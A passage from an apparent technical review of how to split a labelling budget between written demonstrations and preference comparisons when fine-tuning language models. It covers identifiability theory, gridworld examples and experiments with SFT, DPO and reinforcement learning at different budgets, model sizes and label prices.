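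*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that, with unlimited labels, comparisons with Bradley-Terry errors reveal more about a reward than perfect comparisons do. Perfect comparisons show only which trajectory is better. If people choose the better trajectory 95% of the time in one pair and 55% in another, the frequencies also show how much better it is in each pair.

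The same applies to demonstrations, which weakens the reason behind Proposition 1. A perfect annotator never demonstrates a poor route, so perfect demonstrations reveal little about which poor routes are worse. An annotator who makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones gradually reveals which are worse. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited demonstrations of this kind determine the reward in every situation the agent can reach, except for changes that do not affect which behaviour is best in that environment. Both results depend on people making mistakes in exactly the way the model assumes, which Skalse and colleagues consider unlikely. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) is more cautious. It allows some slack in each inequality, then intersects the regions obtained from several imperfect demonstrators.

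The proposition has a more serious problem when outcomes depend on chance. Its proof assumes that a demonstrated trajectory is better than every alternative from the same start, which is reasonable if each action has a fixed result, as in both domains of Larian and colleagues' main experiments. Suppose instead that an agent must choose between a safe option worth 4 points and a gamble with equal chances of 10 and 0. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the safe option were worth 6, the agent should refuse the gamble. Perfect comparisons of the three outcomes would rank the safe option in the middle in both cases, so they could not settle the choice, but a single demonstration would. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, in a fixed environment, trajectories from an optimal policy are always enough to work out an optimal policy, but perfect comparisons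 are not always enough when outcomes are random.

Proposition 1 also favors comparisons by definition, because it lets them cover any two trajectories. In the six-cell grid, there are about a million sequences of ten moves from one corner, and about 550 billion pairs of sequences. Most of those comparisons would be redundant, but a real annotator sees only a small sample, and random sampling may miss the informative ones.

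The choice of pairs is even more limited for language models. The prompt is the starting point, and annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt. Unlimited comparisons of this kind correspond to what Larian and colleagues call corrections. These comparisons can rank two poor answers, so the argument against demonstrations still holds, but they cannot rank answers to different prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no training method relying on such comparisons alone can always select the preferred model. If one model is better on some prompts and a second model on others, win-or-loss verdicts within each prompt don't show which improvements matter more. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) likewise finds that preference data cannot guarantee the best outcome, although adding a small amount of numerical feedback, such as flags on especially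 poor answers, largely solves the problem.

A smaller feasible region doesn't necessarily produce better behaviour. Brown and Niekum prove that any reward in the optimal policy's region leads to behaviour as good as the annotator's in the same environment, provided the reward isn't the same everywhere. In the six-cell grid, comparisons reduce the region from 5.1% of the disc to 2% or less, but the agent takes the same routes as before.

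Brown and Niekum also found that volume can be a poor guide for choosing demonstrations. On 20 random grids with eight features, they tested an older method that picks demonstrations to shrink the estimated volume. It stopped after an average of 5 to 8 demonstrated actions, depending on how precisely it estimated the volume, and the resulting agents chose a wrong action in 19 to 31% of situations. Their own method, which selects demonstrations until they cover every inequality that matters, used about 17 actions, and its agents chose wrongly in 0.7% of situations. Part of the gap came from ties and from the difficulty of estimating volumes in eight dimensions, neither of which affects Larian and colleagues' two-feature sweep in the same way. But that sweep measured only volume, so it doesn't show how well an agent would have acted after 5 or 20 queries of each kind.

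The order of poor options starts to matter when the environment changes. Brown and colleagues describe an agent with three actions, each leading to a different state. A demonstration shows which state is best but not how the other two compare. That is enough until the agent can no longer reach the best state and has to choose between the others. In the six-cell grid, suppose the bottom row floods, so that each of its three cells takes two steps to cross instead of one. The route around the grey cell then has six more white steps than the direct route, up from three. Crossing the grey cell is now better, because its penalty equals only four white steps. An agent taught by demonstrations before the flood might have settled on a penalty of ten and would keep going around. An agent that had also learned from the comparison of the two poor routes would know that the penalty is at most five, and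 would cross. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback of every kind in one environment can leave uncertainty about the reward that matters in another, so comparisons reduce this risk but don't remove it.

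## Written answers or preference pairs for a language model

Researchers can only rank demonstrations and comparisons for a language model by training models on them and testing the results. They can't calculate how many wrong rewards each label rules out, the way they can in a gridworld. In the most direct test, released in February 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues carried out more than 1,000 training runs, varying the budget and the split between the two kinds of feedback.

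### Four tasks and five splits

The runs started from base models, which have only been pretrained. Most used Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B, and others used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the same families as a check. For each of four tasks, Raghavendra and colleagues varied the budget from 100 to 20,000 examples. They also varied the *SFT share*, the fraction of the budget that goes to demonstrations, using values of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. With a budget of 10,000 examples and a share of 25%, a model went through SFT on 2,500 demonstrations and then DPO on 7,500 comparisons.

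| Task | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Reddit users' summaries of posts | Human verdicts on pairs of summaries | How often GPT-4o prefers the output to a reference summary |
| Helpfulness | The highest-rated response to a prompt | The highest-rated response against the lowest-rated | How often GPT-4o prefers the output to a reference reply |
| Instruction following | Responses that obey precise constraints | Pairs of such responses | Accuracy on IFEval, which checks the constraints |
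| School mathematics | Solutions by GPT-4o with correct final answers | Pairs of solutions that GPT-4o had scored | Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of word problems |

The summarisation data come closest to what "demonstration" and "comparison" usually mean. The helpfulness demonstrations and comparisons come from the same ratings, so they take equal work to obtain. GPT-4o judged two of the tasks and supplied the labels for a third, and Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that its biases may have affected the results.

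The paper's budget leaves out computing costs. Training on 10,000 mathematics examples took about an hour on a graphics processor that rents for $1.75 an hour. That works out to roughly $0.0002 per example, although the paper gives $0.00001. The higher figure is negligible next to the price of a human label, but it is about a sixth of the $0.0011 that each GPT-4o comparison cost.

### Which split won at which budget

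Spending the whole budget on demonstrations worked best below about 1,000 examples. As the budget grew, the best share of comparisons rose, and Raghavendra and colleagues recommend a ratio of about three comparisons to one demonstration. They saw similar patterns when they replaced DPO with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from answers marked individually as good or bad.

A poor split could waste most of a budget. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with an SFT share of 25% (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons) did about as well as 20,000 with a share of 75% (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons). The extra 13,750 demonstrations and 1,250 comparisons made almost no difference, which is what the two-term model predicts once demonstrations have nearly reached their error floor. At the prices paid for GPT-4o's annotations, the smaller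 set would cost $7 and the larger $40. If people earning $50 an hour did the work at WebGPT's pace, a demonstration would cost roughly $20 and a comparison roughly $13, bringing the totals to about $74,000 and $365,000.

In mathematics, the best split between demonstrations and preference pairs was only modestly better than demonstrations alone, even at large budgets.

The ranking does reverse, but only between demonstrations alone and a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons. Comparisons alone gave poor results even at large budgets. Wang and colleagues later found the same when they studied near-best splits on mostly the same datasets, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. When they considered unequal label prices, they dropped the option of buying no demonstrations because it "consistently underperforms other ratios".

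Their results also make the figure of 1,000 examples look less certain. Below 5,000 examples, scores were noisy and the ranking of the splits changed from one budget to the next, most noticeably for instruction following with Llama and mathematics with Qwen 2.5. For Qwen on summarisation, demonstrations made the model worse at first and helped only at larger budgets. Wang and colleagues repeat the claim that demonstrations alone are best at around 1,000 examples, but cite the original experiments as their source.

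The training settings may also explain part of the early lead. Raghavendra and colleagues used a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, ten times smaller for DPO than for SFT. They trained in batches of 16 and went through the data twice, so a model trained on 200 comparisons received only 25 small updates. So few small updates may not change a base model much, however informative the comparisons are. Low learning rates are normal for DPO, but with more passes over a small dataset, comparisons might have become useful at a lower budget.

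### The cold-start problem

Comparisons alone failed most clearly in mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the *cold-start problem*: preference fine-tuning works badly on a model that doesn't yet produce answers of roughly the right kind. One of their sample problems shows what goes wrong. Gloria can buy either a pair of boots or two pairs of heels that together cost $5 less. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The Llama base model and three models trained from it gave these answers:

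| Training | Answer | Average length over 50 problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | "The boots cost $200", with no working | 289 characters |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Clear steps, but subtracts the $5 and gets $94 | 426 |
| 10,000 comparisons | Numbered lines that soon repeat, with no final answer | 568 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | Clear steps and the right answer, $104 | 446 |

The base model often answers with a bare number, even when the prompt asks for numbered steps. DPO penalises large departures from a frozen copy of the starting model. If the starting model is the base model, a worked solution counts as a large departure, so DPO moves the model only part of the way towards worked solutions. SFT avoids this problem because it directly raises the probability of the demonstrated format. The model after SFT then becomes the reference for DPO, and worked solutions no longer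 count as a departure.

The mathematics of DPO shows how strong this effect can be. If answers have rewards $r$, the ideal solution to the objective behind DPO satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\; e^{\,(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose that the base model is a billion times more likely to write a particular bare answer than a particular worked solution, and that the worked solution has a reward one point higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in most of the experiments, this difference in reward multiplies the odds of the worked solution by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the bare answer is still about 45,000 times more likely. If SFT first reduced the initial ratio from a billion to a hundred, the same difference in reward would make the worked solution about 220 times more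 likely than the bare answer.

Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 would also almost close the gap in this example, since $e^{20}$ is about 485 million. But when Raghavendra and colleagues tested lower values of $\beta$ on the base model with 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, mathematics scores rose only slightly, which suggests that the penalty is not the whole problem.

The way the pairs were generated may be another cause. Raghavendra and colleagues generated the mathematics pairs with a Llama model already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, because they wanted a model with some mathematical ability. Both answers in a pair would therefore usually have been worked solutions. The DPO loss can fall when the preferred solution becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, even if a bare answer remains more probable than either.

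This also means that the mathematics runs with an SFT share of zero depended on 1,000 demonstrations that the budget didn't count. A team without a model already trained on such demonstrations would have to collect them first or compare the base model's own answers. If its budget were 1,000 labels, collecting the demonstrations would leave none for comparisons.

A small number of demonstrations solved most of the problem. Raghavendra and colleagues took 10,000 examples and tried using 10%, 1% or none of them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations. Using up to about 10% for demonstrations raised GSM8K results by 15 to 20%, while instruction following improved more gradually. They also checked 50 mathematics answers by hand. The model trained only on comparisons had learned to attempt several steps but not to follow the exact format, while the model that began with 1,000 demonstrations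 did both.

Some of that gain may come from better formatting rather than better mathematics. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tested a Qwen 2.5 3B model on the same benchmark without training it on the task. The model gave the right number for 62.9% of the problems, but a strict grader that also required a particular format accepted only 10.7%. A few hundred demonstrations could plausibly close much of a gap like that without teaching the model any arithmetic.

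The cold start also depends on the training method. *From SFT to RL* (2026) compared DPO with ORPO, which combines the SFT loss and a preference loss, on models that detect security flaws in code. Making five passes over the demonstrations before the preference stage, instead of one, improved the final DPO score by 34.9% and the ORPO score by 14.5%. The extra passes required no new annotation. ORPO scored higher than DPO after one pass but lower after five. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) likewise finds that DPO alone often fails to beat SFT on larger models such as Llama 3.1 8B, and that ORPO seems to depend less on a prior SFT stage.

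A more ambitious approach is to let demonstrations inform the reward as well. In the usual sequence, demonstrations shape the starting model, and the reward model learns only from comparisons. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, instead solve

$$\max_\theta\; w_1 L_1(\pi_\theta) + L_2(R_\theta), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi L_3(\pi; R_\theta).$$

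Here $L_1$ measures how likely the demonstrations are under the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $L_2$ measures how well the reward $R_\theta$ predicts the comparisons. The constraint makes $\pi_\theta$ the policy that maximizes this reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. A reward that gives the demonstrated answers low values therefore scores badly on $L_1$, even if it fits every comparison. Setting $w_1 = 0$ gives the standard approach, in which reward modelling and reinforcement learning are separate steps.

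Li and colleagues report that training on both kinds of data jointly has the clearest advantage over existing methods when one kind is scarce or of poor quality. The joint method may need much more computation. If its advantage holds up, the best split found for SFT followed by DPO may not be best for a team that trains on both together.

### When demonstrations and comparisons differ in price

The results so far count a demonstration and a comparison as one example each. Raghavendra and colleagues also replotted their results for mathematics and instruction following at demonstration-to-comparison price ratios of 10:1, 5:1, 2:1, 1:1 and 1:5. At 10:1, the price of 1,000 demonstrations buys 10,000 comparisons, and at 1:5 it buys 200. Spending mainly on demonstrations was worthwhile only at small budgets or when a demonstration was much cheaper than a comparison. At most of the other ratios,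 they recommend some initial SFT and then more comparisons.

These results come from rescaling the budget axis of existing runs, which assumes that a label's price is unrelated to its quality. The price scenarios therefore show only what happens if the same demonstration becomes more expensive. In practice, a team may pay 10 times as much for a demonstration because an expert writes it, and the expert's answer may teach the model things that a cheaper one would not.

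Price also determines how much of the budget a small SFT share uses. If 10% of the labels are demonstrations, they account for 10% of spending at equal prices, but for 57% at 12:1, the ratio for attorneys and generalists. At that ratio, a team would want to know whether 100 demonstrations could work as well as 1,000. Raghavendra and colleagues found large benefits from even minimal SFT, but between zero and 25% they tested only 1% and 10%, so their runs don't precisely locate the smallest share that is enough.

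### Four emails or 500 comparisons

The smallest budgets arise when one person wants a model to write the way they do. Few people would label thousands of examples for that. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, tested how far a handful of demonstrations could go. Their method, DITTO, uses each demonstration many times over:

1. Train the model briefly on the demonstrations by SFT.
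2. For each demonstration, have the model write several answers of its own to the same prompt.
3. Treat the person's answer as the winner against each of the model's answers.
4. Train on these pairs with DPO, then generate new answers from the updated model and repeat.

The training pairs don't require the person to compare answers. In 70% of them, the person's answer is paired with one from the current model, and in another 20%, with one from an earlier version. The remaining 10% pair a later version's answer with an earlier one's, on the assumption that the model improves with each round.

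Shaikh and colleagues first trained models on the writing of 20 authors, with seven texts from each. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like the author. Averaged over two collections of emails, blog posts and news articles, DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with other methods, and ordinary SFT on the same texts won 65%. Later demonstrations helped less than earlier ones. Going from one to three improved the win rate by 11.9%, and going from one to seven improved it by 15.4%.

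In one study, 16 participants each supplied four emails and then chose between outputs on new tasks without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, SFT 55.5%, and GPT-4 with the same emails in its prompt 51.6%. Participants could start from a GPT-4 draft and often changed nearly half of it, so many of the demonstrations were edited drafts rather than emails written from scratch.

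To compare the two kinds of feedback directly, one of the authors supplied four demonstrations for DITTO and labelled 500 pairs of outputs for DPO. When the pairs came from the original model, the 500 comparisons gave no improvement relative to DITTO. Even the preferred outputs were unlike what the person would have written, so choosing between them could not teach the model to write that way. When the pairs came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, comparisons did help, but 500 were not enough to match DITTO. If each comparison took 30 seconds, 500 would take more than four hours, far longer than most people need to write four emails.

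One person did the labelling, and Shaikh and colleagues call the test a preliminary approximation. They measured each win rate on only 20 pairs of outputs. DITTO also kept generating new pairs during training, while DPO used a fixed set. In a separate test, DITTO's win rate fell from 70% to 57% when it generated all its pairs at the start, so some of its advantage comes from the training method and would not apply to demonstrations used in other ways.

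The finding that demonstrations alone are best below 1,000 examples is about which labels to buy. DITTO shows that a team can still train on those demonstrations with a preference loss, at no extra annotation cost, and on these writing tasks that worked better than SFT alone. DITTO did require a model that already followed instructions. When Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned the Mistral base model on the demonstrations by SFT, it won only about 10% of its matches against DITTO. They suspect that a handful of examples cannot teach both general instruction following and a personal style. DITTO also took longer to train, at 15 minutes on seven demonstrations compared with two for SFT, and some of the resulting models refused to write code.

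Later work on personalisation suggests that a few comparisons from a new user can be enough if the system has already learned from other people's comparisons. For *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), 20 people each compared the same 600 pairs of interface designs, giving 12,000 verdicts. The system started from a model of shared preferences learned from these verdicts. In a study with 12 new users, eight comparisons per person were then enough to beat both generic prompts and prompts based on a user profile. The study did not test demonstrations, which would be hard to collect from people who cannot design an interface. The eight comparisons are cheap only for an organisation that has already paid for the 12,000 or can spread that cost over many users.

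### Stronger starting models

The main test used small models, none newer than 2024. Most teams now start from an *instruct model*, which its developer has already trained to follow instructions. That training already used a large number of demonstrations, so a cold start should be less likely.

Li trained Qwen 2.5 instruct models of four sizes on the same set of school mathematics problems. SFT used reference solutions, and DPO used preference pairs generated from the models' own answers. The table gives the percentage of test problems for which a strict grader accepted the model's answer.

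| Parameters | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 |
| 3 billion | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 |
| 7 billion | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 |

Here the ranking reverses with model size at a fixed amount of data. Demonstrations were better at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but at 7 billion they added almost nothing, while comparisons added eight points. A likely reason is that the largest model could already solve most of the problems, so it had little to learn from the reference solutions. It could still learn from comparisons of its own answers which of its habits led to mistakes. In the two-term model, this is the effect of prior knowledge, which lowers the crossover point.

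Formatting could also account for about half of the 7-billion model's 7.4-point deficit, because after SFT the model lost 3.9 points to correct answers in the wrong format. The largest model also used LoRA, a form of training that updates only a small set of added parameters. Li repeated the 3-billion runs with LoRA and the order stayed the same, so LoRA probably doesn't explain the reversal.

The same experiments suggest that these rankings apply only to the skill a model trains on. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five training methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K, but by only 0.54 on MATH, a harder set of problems, and by 0.47 on tests of general reasoning. Raghavendra and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single skill, as did Wang and colleagues, so a team buying feedback for a general assistant cannot assume that the same split would be best.

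DPO and KTO are also offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of answers. Many developers now use online reinforcement learning, where a program or reward model scores new answers throughout training. The second part of the budget then pays for prompts with checkable answers or for training a reward model. *SPEAR* (2026) reports such an experiment with Qwen3-4B on MATH, using solutions written by a stronger model. The experiment increased the share of data used for SFT in steps of 10% and used the rest for reinforcement learning. A small SFT share was better than none, 30% was best, and larger shares made the final model gradually worse. According to the paper, this is probably because too much SFT makes the model's attempts less varied, leaving reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to choose from.

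With a strong enough model, poor demonstrations can be worse than none. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about video. On one of three benchmarks, the model scored 67.1 before training and 64.0 after SFT on worked reasoning that the researchers considered low in quality. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 71.2, but reinforcement learning after SFT reached only 64.3. On all three benchmarks, reinforcement learning alone scored highest, and both versions that included SFT scored below the original model. Better demonstrations might have helped, so this is mainly evidence against buying poor ones.

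The score after SFT is an unreliable way to judge demonstrations. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a model with a higher score after SFT can end up significantly worse than a lower-scoring one once both go through the same reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to demonstrations that differ too much from what the model would write. A team that picks demonstrations by their SFT score could therefore discover a bad choice only after running reinforcement learning.

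None of these newer experiments repeats the original test, with DPO and no demonstrations, on a large base model from 2026, but they suggest checking the model's own attempts before buying demonstrations. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises skipping task-specific SFT only if an instruct model already produces varied, well-formed attempts, some right and some wrong. If the model gets the format wrong or handles the subject poorly, a few hundred to a few thousand good demonstrations are often enough.

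## How exact the split between the two needs to be

A team advised to buy about three comparisons for every demonstration may wonder how much it would lose by buying two, or one. The experiments behind that advice mostly tested SFT shares 25 percentage points apart, and the best share varied with the task, the model and the budget. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for every split that comes close to the best, instead of trying to find the exact best one.

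### Which splits count as near-optimal

Let $P(r)$ be the score of a model trained on a fixed budget with an SFT share of $r$. The *near-optimal region* at tolerance $\varepsilon$ is

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \Big\{\, r : P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} P(r') \,\Big\}.$$

At a tolerance of 10%, the region includes every split that scores at least 90% as high as the best one. Suppose a small and a large model get these invented scores:

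| SFT share | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 58 | 78 | 80 | 75 | 70 |
| Large model | 70 | 90 | 88 | 80 | 74 |

The small model's best score is 80, and a split needs at least 72 to be near-optimal. Splits from 25% to 75%, half of the full range, meet that threshold. For the large model the threshold is 81, and only the 25% and 50% splits meet it. The best share is 50% for the small model and 25% for the large one, but using 50% on the large model would lose only two points. Wang and colleagues measure transfer by the fraction of the small model's near-optimal splits that are also near-optimal on the large model, which is two out of three here.

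### How wide the region is

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, plus one with 14 billion. They tested the five shares in the table above with budgets of up to 15,000 labels. The tasks were again school mathematics, instruction following, summarisation and helpfulness. This time, they scored summaries by word overlap with a reference summary and used a small reward model to score helpfulness.

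In most runs, the rest of the budget paid for comparisons, which the model learned from by DPO. A second set of runs on the Llama models spent it on prompts for *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), an online method. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, four in these runs, and a program or reward model gives each answer a score $r_i$. The *advantage* of an answer is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

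Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and limits how much one update can change the model.

For Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the near-optimal region covered 55 to 75% of the range of splits on most tasks, at a tolerance of 10%. The region generally widened with model size, and splits that were near-optimal on small models mostly remained so on larger ones. The single best split carried over less reliably, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family. GRPO gave the same pattern with somewhat more noise.

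Most of these results come from one run per setting. On mathematics and summarisation with Llama, the pattern also held over three random seeds and with nine shares instead of five. Every run used LoRA, which may have affected the results. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) found that updating all the parameters consistently beat LoRA on a model about the size of GPT-2, and that DPO added little to good SFT. LoRA made almost no difference in Li's test at 3 billion parameters, so it may be a problem only for very small models.

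### What a 10% tolerance permits

The range of acceptable splits widens with model size partly because larger models score higher and the tolerance is a percentage of the best score. Suppose three splits score 2, 5 and 7 points below the best one on both a small and a large model. If the small model's best score is 30, a 10% tolerance allows a loss of 3 points, and only one of the three splits qualifies. If the large model's best score is 80, the tolerance allows a loss of 8 points and all three qualify, even though each split loses the same number of points on both models.

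To check this, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a fixed margin in points, set by the smallest model's best score. The region still widened for Qwen. For Llama, it widened and then narrowed on instruction following, and on mathematics only one split qualified for the 8-billion-parameter model. The smallest Llama model did so much worse than the largest at mathematics that the margin based on its score was very strict for the largest. Although the regions were generally narrower, near-optimal splits still transferred better than the single best split in three of the four settings. So the wide regions of large models don't fully explain their overlap with those of small models.

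A percentage of the best score can also be a lenient standard when the model was already good before training. On helpfulness, Qwen 2.5 7B scored about 2.0 untrained and about 2.3 after training on the larger budgets. A 10% tolerance would accept a split that scored only 2.07, losing about three quarters of the improvement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the region of acceptable splits may be wide here partly because the model had little left to gain.

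Helpfulness scores have a further problem if the reward model learned from comparisons, because comparisons don't fix the absolute level of its scores. Adding ten points to every score would raise the best to 12.3 and the untrained model's to 12.0, which would be well within the tolerance. Defining the tolerance as a share of the improvement avoids both problems. Keeping 90% of the gain from 2.0 to 2.3 would require a score of 2.27, or 12.27 after the shift.

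### Choosing the split with a small model

Because near-optimal splits mostly transfer, Wang and colleagues propose using a small model as a proxy for the large one:

1. Train the smallest model in the family with each of the five SFT shares, using the budget planned for the large model.
2. Choose a tolerance between 5 and 10%, and find the lowest and highest near-optimal shares.
3. Train the large model with the share halfway between them.

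In the invented example, a 10% tolerance gives a range of 25% to 75%, with a midpoint of 50%. At that midpoint, the large model scores 88, compared with its best score of 90. The midpoint is safer than either end because the range can shift a little between models and still include it.

Wang and colleagues tested the procedure on their existing runs with Llama and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. On the large model, the chosen share met a 5% tolerance in 94.3% of cases and a 10% tolerance in 97.1%. These percentages match 33 and 34 cases out of 35, so they may differ by only one case.

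They also compared choosing the SFT share from small-model sweeps with always using 50%. The table shows how often each approach gave a near-optimal share for the larger model.

| Task and family | Tolerance | Small-model sweep | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Llama | 5% | 95% | 20% |
| Helpfulness, Llama | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Instruction following, Llama | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| Instruction following, Llama | 10% | 95% | 70% |
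| Instruction following, Qwen 2.5 | 5% | 90% | 60% |
| Instruction following, Qwen 2.5 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The sweep clearly helps at the stricter tolerance. But a fixed share of 50% is a weak alternative because earlier experiments had already pointed to about 25%, which the comparison doesn't include.

The sweep needs little computing. Five runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on 10,000 labels took about 100 minutes on one graphics processor and cost about $2.10, the same as a single run of the 8-billion-parameter model. The labels cost far more, and Wang and colleagues leave the cost of the sweep out of their budget. An SFT share of 100% requires 10,000 demonstrations and a share of zero requires 10,000 comparisons, so a team deciding how to split a budget of 10,000 labels would need 20,000 labels for the sweep. At roughly $20 per demonstration and $13 per comparison, these would cost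 $330,000, twice the price of an even split of 10,000. Without the two extreme shares, the sweep would still require 7,500 labels of each kind.

The procedure therefore suits teams that use machine-made labels or already have a large dataset for a similar task. For a team buying new human labels, the width of the region is more useful, because it suggests that a rough guess at the split will often be good enough.

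Small runs can also mislead because of their training settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that a slight increase in the learning rate could reverse which of two pretraining datasets looked better on a small model. With a very low learning rate, the ranking of 23 datasets on the small model was almost the same as on a larger, carefully tuned one. In the experiments on SFT shares, doubling the learning rate or training for fewer passes did not change the main trends, but this was checked on only one task and one model family.

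### Rankings that reverse with model size

Li found that DPO overtook SFT on school mathematics at 7 billion parameters, and nearly the whole ranking of methods reversed with it. This seems to count against using small models as proxies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for SFT and four methods of preference fine-tuning. IPO trains towards a fixed gap between the winner and the loser, and SimPO drops DPO's reference model and corrects for answer length. The lenient grader checked only for the right number, in any format.

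| Method | 1.5 billion, strict | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO's rise from last to first is largely due to format, since it drops to fourth with the lenient grader. The reversal between SFT and DPO is better supported, because DPO still leads by 4.7 points with that grader. However, Li found that a software bug had made supposedly independent runs nearly always identical, and after fixing it reran only the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models. The 7-billion results therefore have no measure of random variation. At 3 billion parameters, two independent DPO runs differed by four points.

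The choice among preference losses mattered much less than model size. Li tested 20 versions of DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs each, and none was significantly better than the original. An online method related to GRPO did best at that size, with 58.0%, but Li didn't run it on the larger models.

Li's reversal and the transfer result are compatible, because Li compared only the two extremes, all demonstrations and all comparisons, on instruct models. A split in the middle contains both kinds of label, so it can remain near-optimal even when the better extreme changes. With a 10% tolerance, both extremes would also count as near-optimal at both model sizes, since DPO reached 90.3% of SFT's score at 1.5 billion parameters and SFT reached 91.1% of DPO's at 7 billion. But the 7-billion model would fall within that tolerance without any further training, because it started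 at 75.8% and 90% of DPO's score is 75.5%.

### When demonstrations cost more

Wang and colleagues also measured the budget in money, with a demonstration costing 1, 2, 5 or 10 times as much as a comparison. The region generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive, on both mathematics and summarisation. Splits still transferred from small models to large ones.

Simple arithmetic may explain part of the widening. At a price ratio of 10:1, with comparisons at a tenth of a cent each as in these experiments, $10 buys the following:

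| Share of money spent on demonstrations | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Demonstrations as a share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 250 | 7,500 | 3% |
| 50% | 500 | 5,000 | 9% |
| 75% | 750 | 2,500 | 23% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |

In the first three splits, demonstrations take 25, 50 and 75% of the budget, but comparisons still make up more than three quarters of the labels because they cost less. If the two cost the same, demonstrations would make up 25, 50 and 75% of the labels. The share of labels that are demonstrations can therefore vary little across a wide range of budget splits.

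The range of near-optimal splits narrowed when a comparison used more of the budget than a demonstration. DPO takes two to three times as much processor time per example as SFT, so for a budget of processor time, Wang and colleagues counted each comparison as two demonstrations. On mathematics with Llama, only one split was near-optimal for the 1-billion model at a 10% tolerance. For the 8-billion model, near-optimal splits covered an average of a quarter of the possible range. A team whose comparisons take longer than its demonstrations would face a similar ratio and should choose its split more carefully.

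### Small budgets and unfamiliar problems

The main analysis leaves out budgets below 5,000 labels because the results there are noisy, so it doesn't retest the earlier finding that demonstrations alone work best below about 1,000 examples. The full curves are also too irregular at small budgets to show whether that finding holds. When Wang and colleagues included budgets down to 1,000, the region still widened with model size and transferred, but less clearly.

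Some of the irregularity at small budgets is real. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on human comparisons of summaries, first with SFT on the winning summaries and then with DPO on the pairs. Averaged over two runs, the untrained model's summaries beat the reference 41% of the time. This rate fell to 20% after training on 230 pairs, and was 31% at 3,000 pairs, 42% at 6,000 and 53% at 12,000. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a little training probably damages a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. Even the best split of a small budget could then leave the model worse than it was before training, so a sweep should include the untrained model's score.

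SFT may do better than online reinforcement learning on small budgets because reinforcement learning starts slowly, according to a theoretical model. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple learner that makes six yes-or-no decisions in a row. SFT corrects every decision, though some of its labels are wrong, while reinforcement learning gives a reward only when all six decisions are right. A learner that guesses gets a reward once in 64 attempts on average, and one that is right 90% of the time on each decision gets it in 53% of attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore speeds up as the learner improves. With 30% of the SFT labels wrong, SFT alone was better on small budgets and reinforcement learning alone was better on large ones.

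The budget in this model covers computing but not labels. That may be why the model predicts, contrary to the annotation experiments, that for a given amount of pretraining, a larger fine-tuning budget calls for a larger share of SFT.

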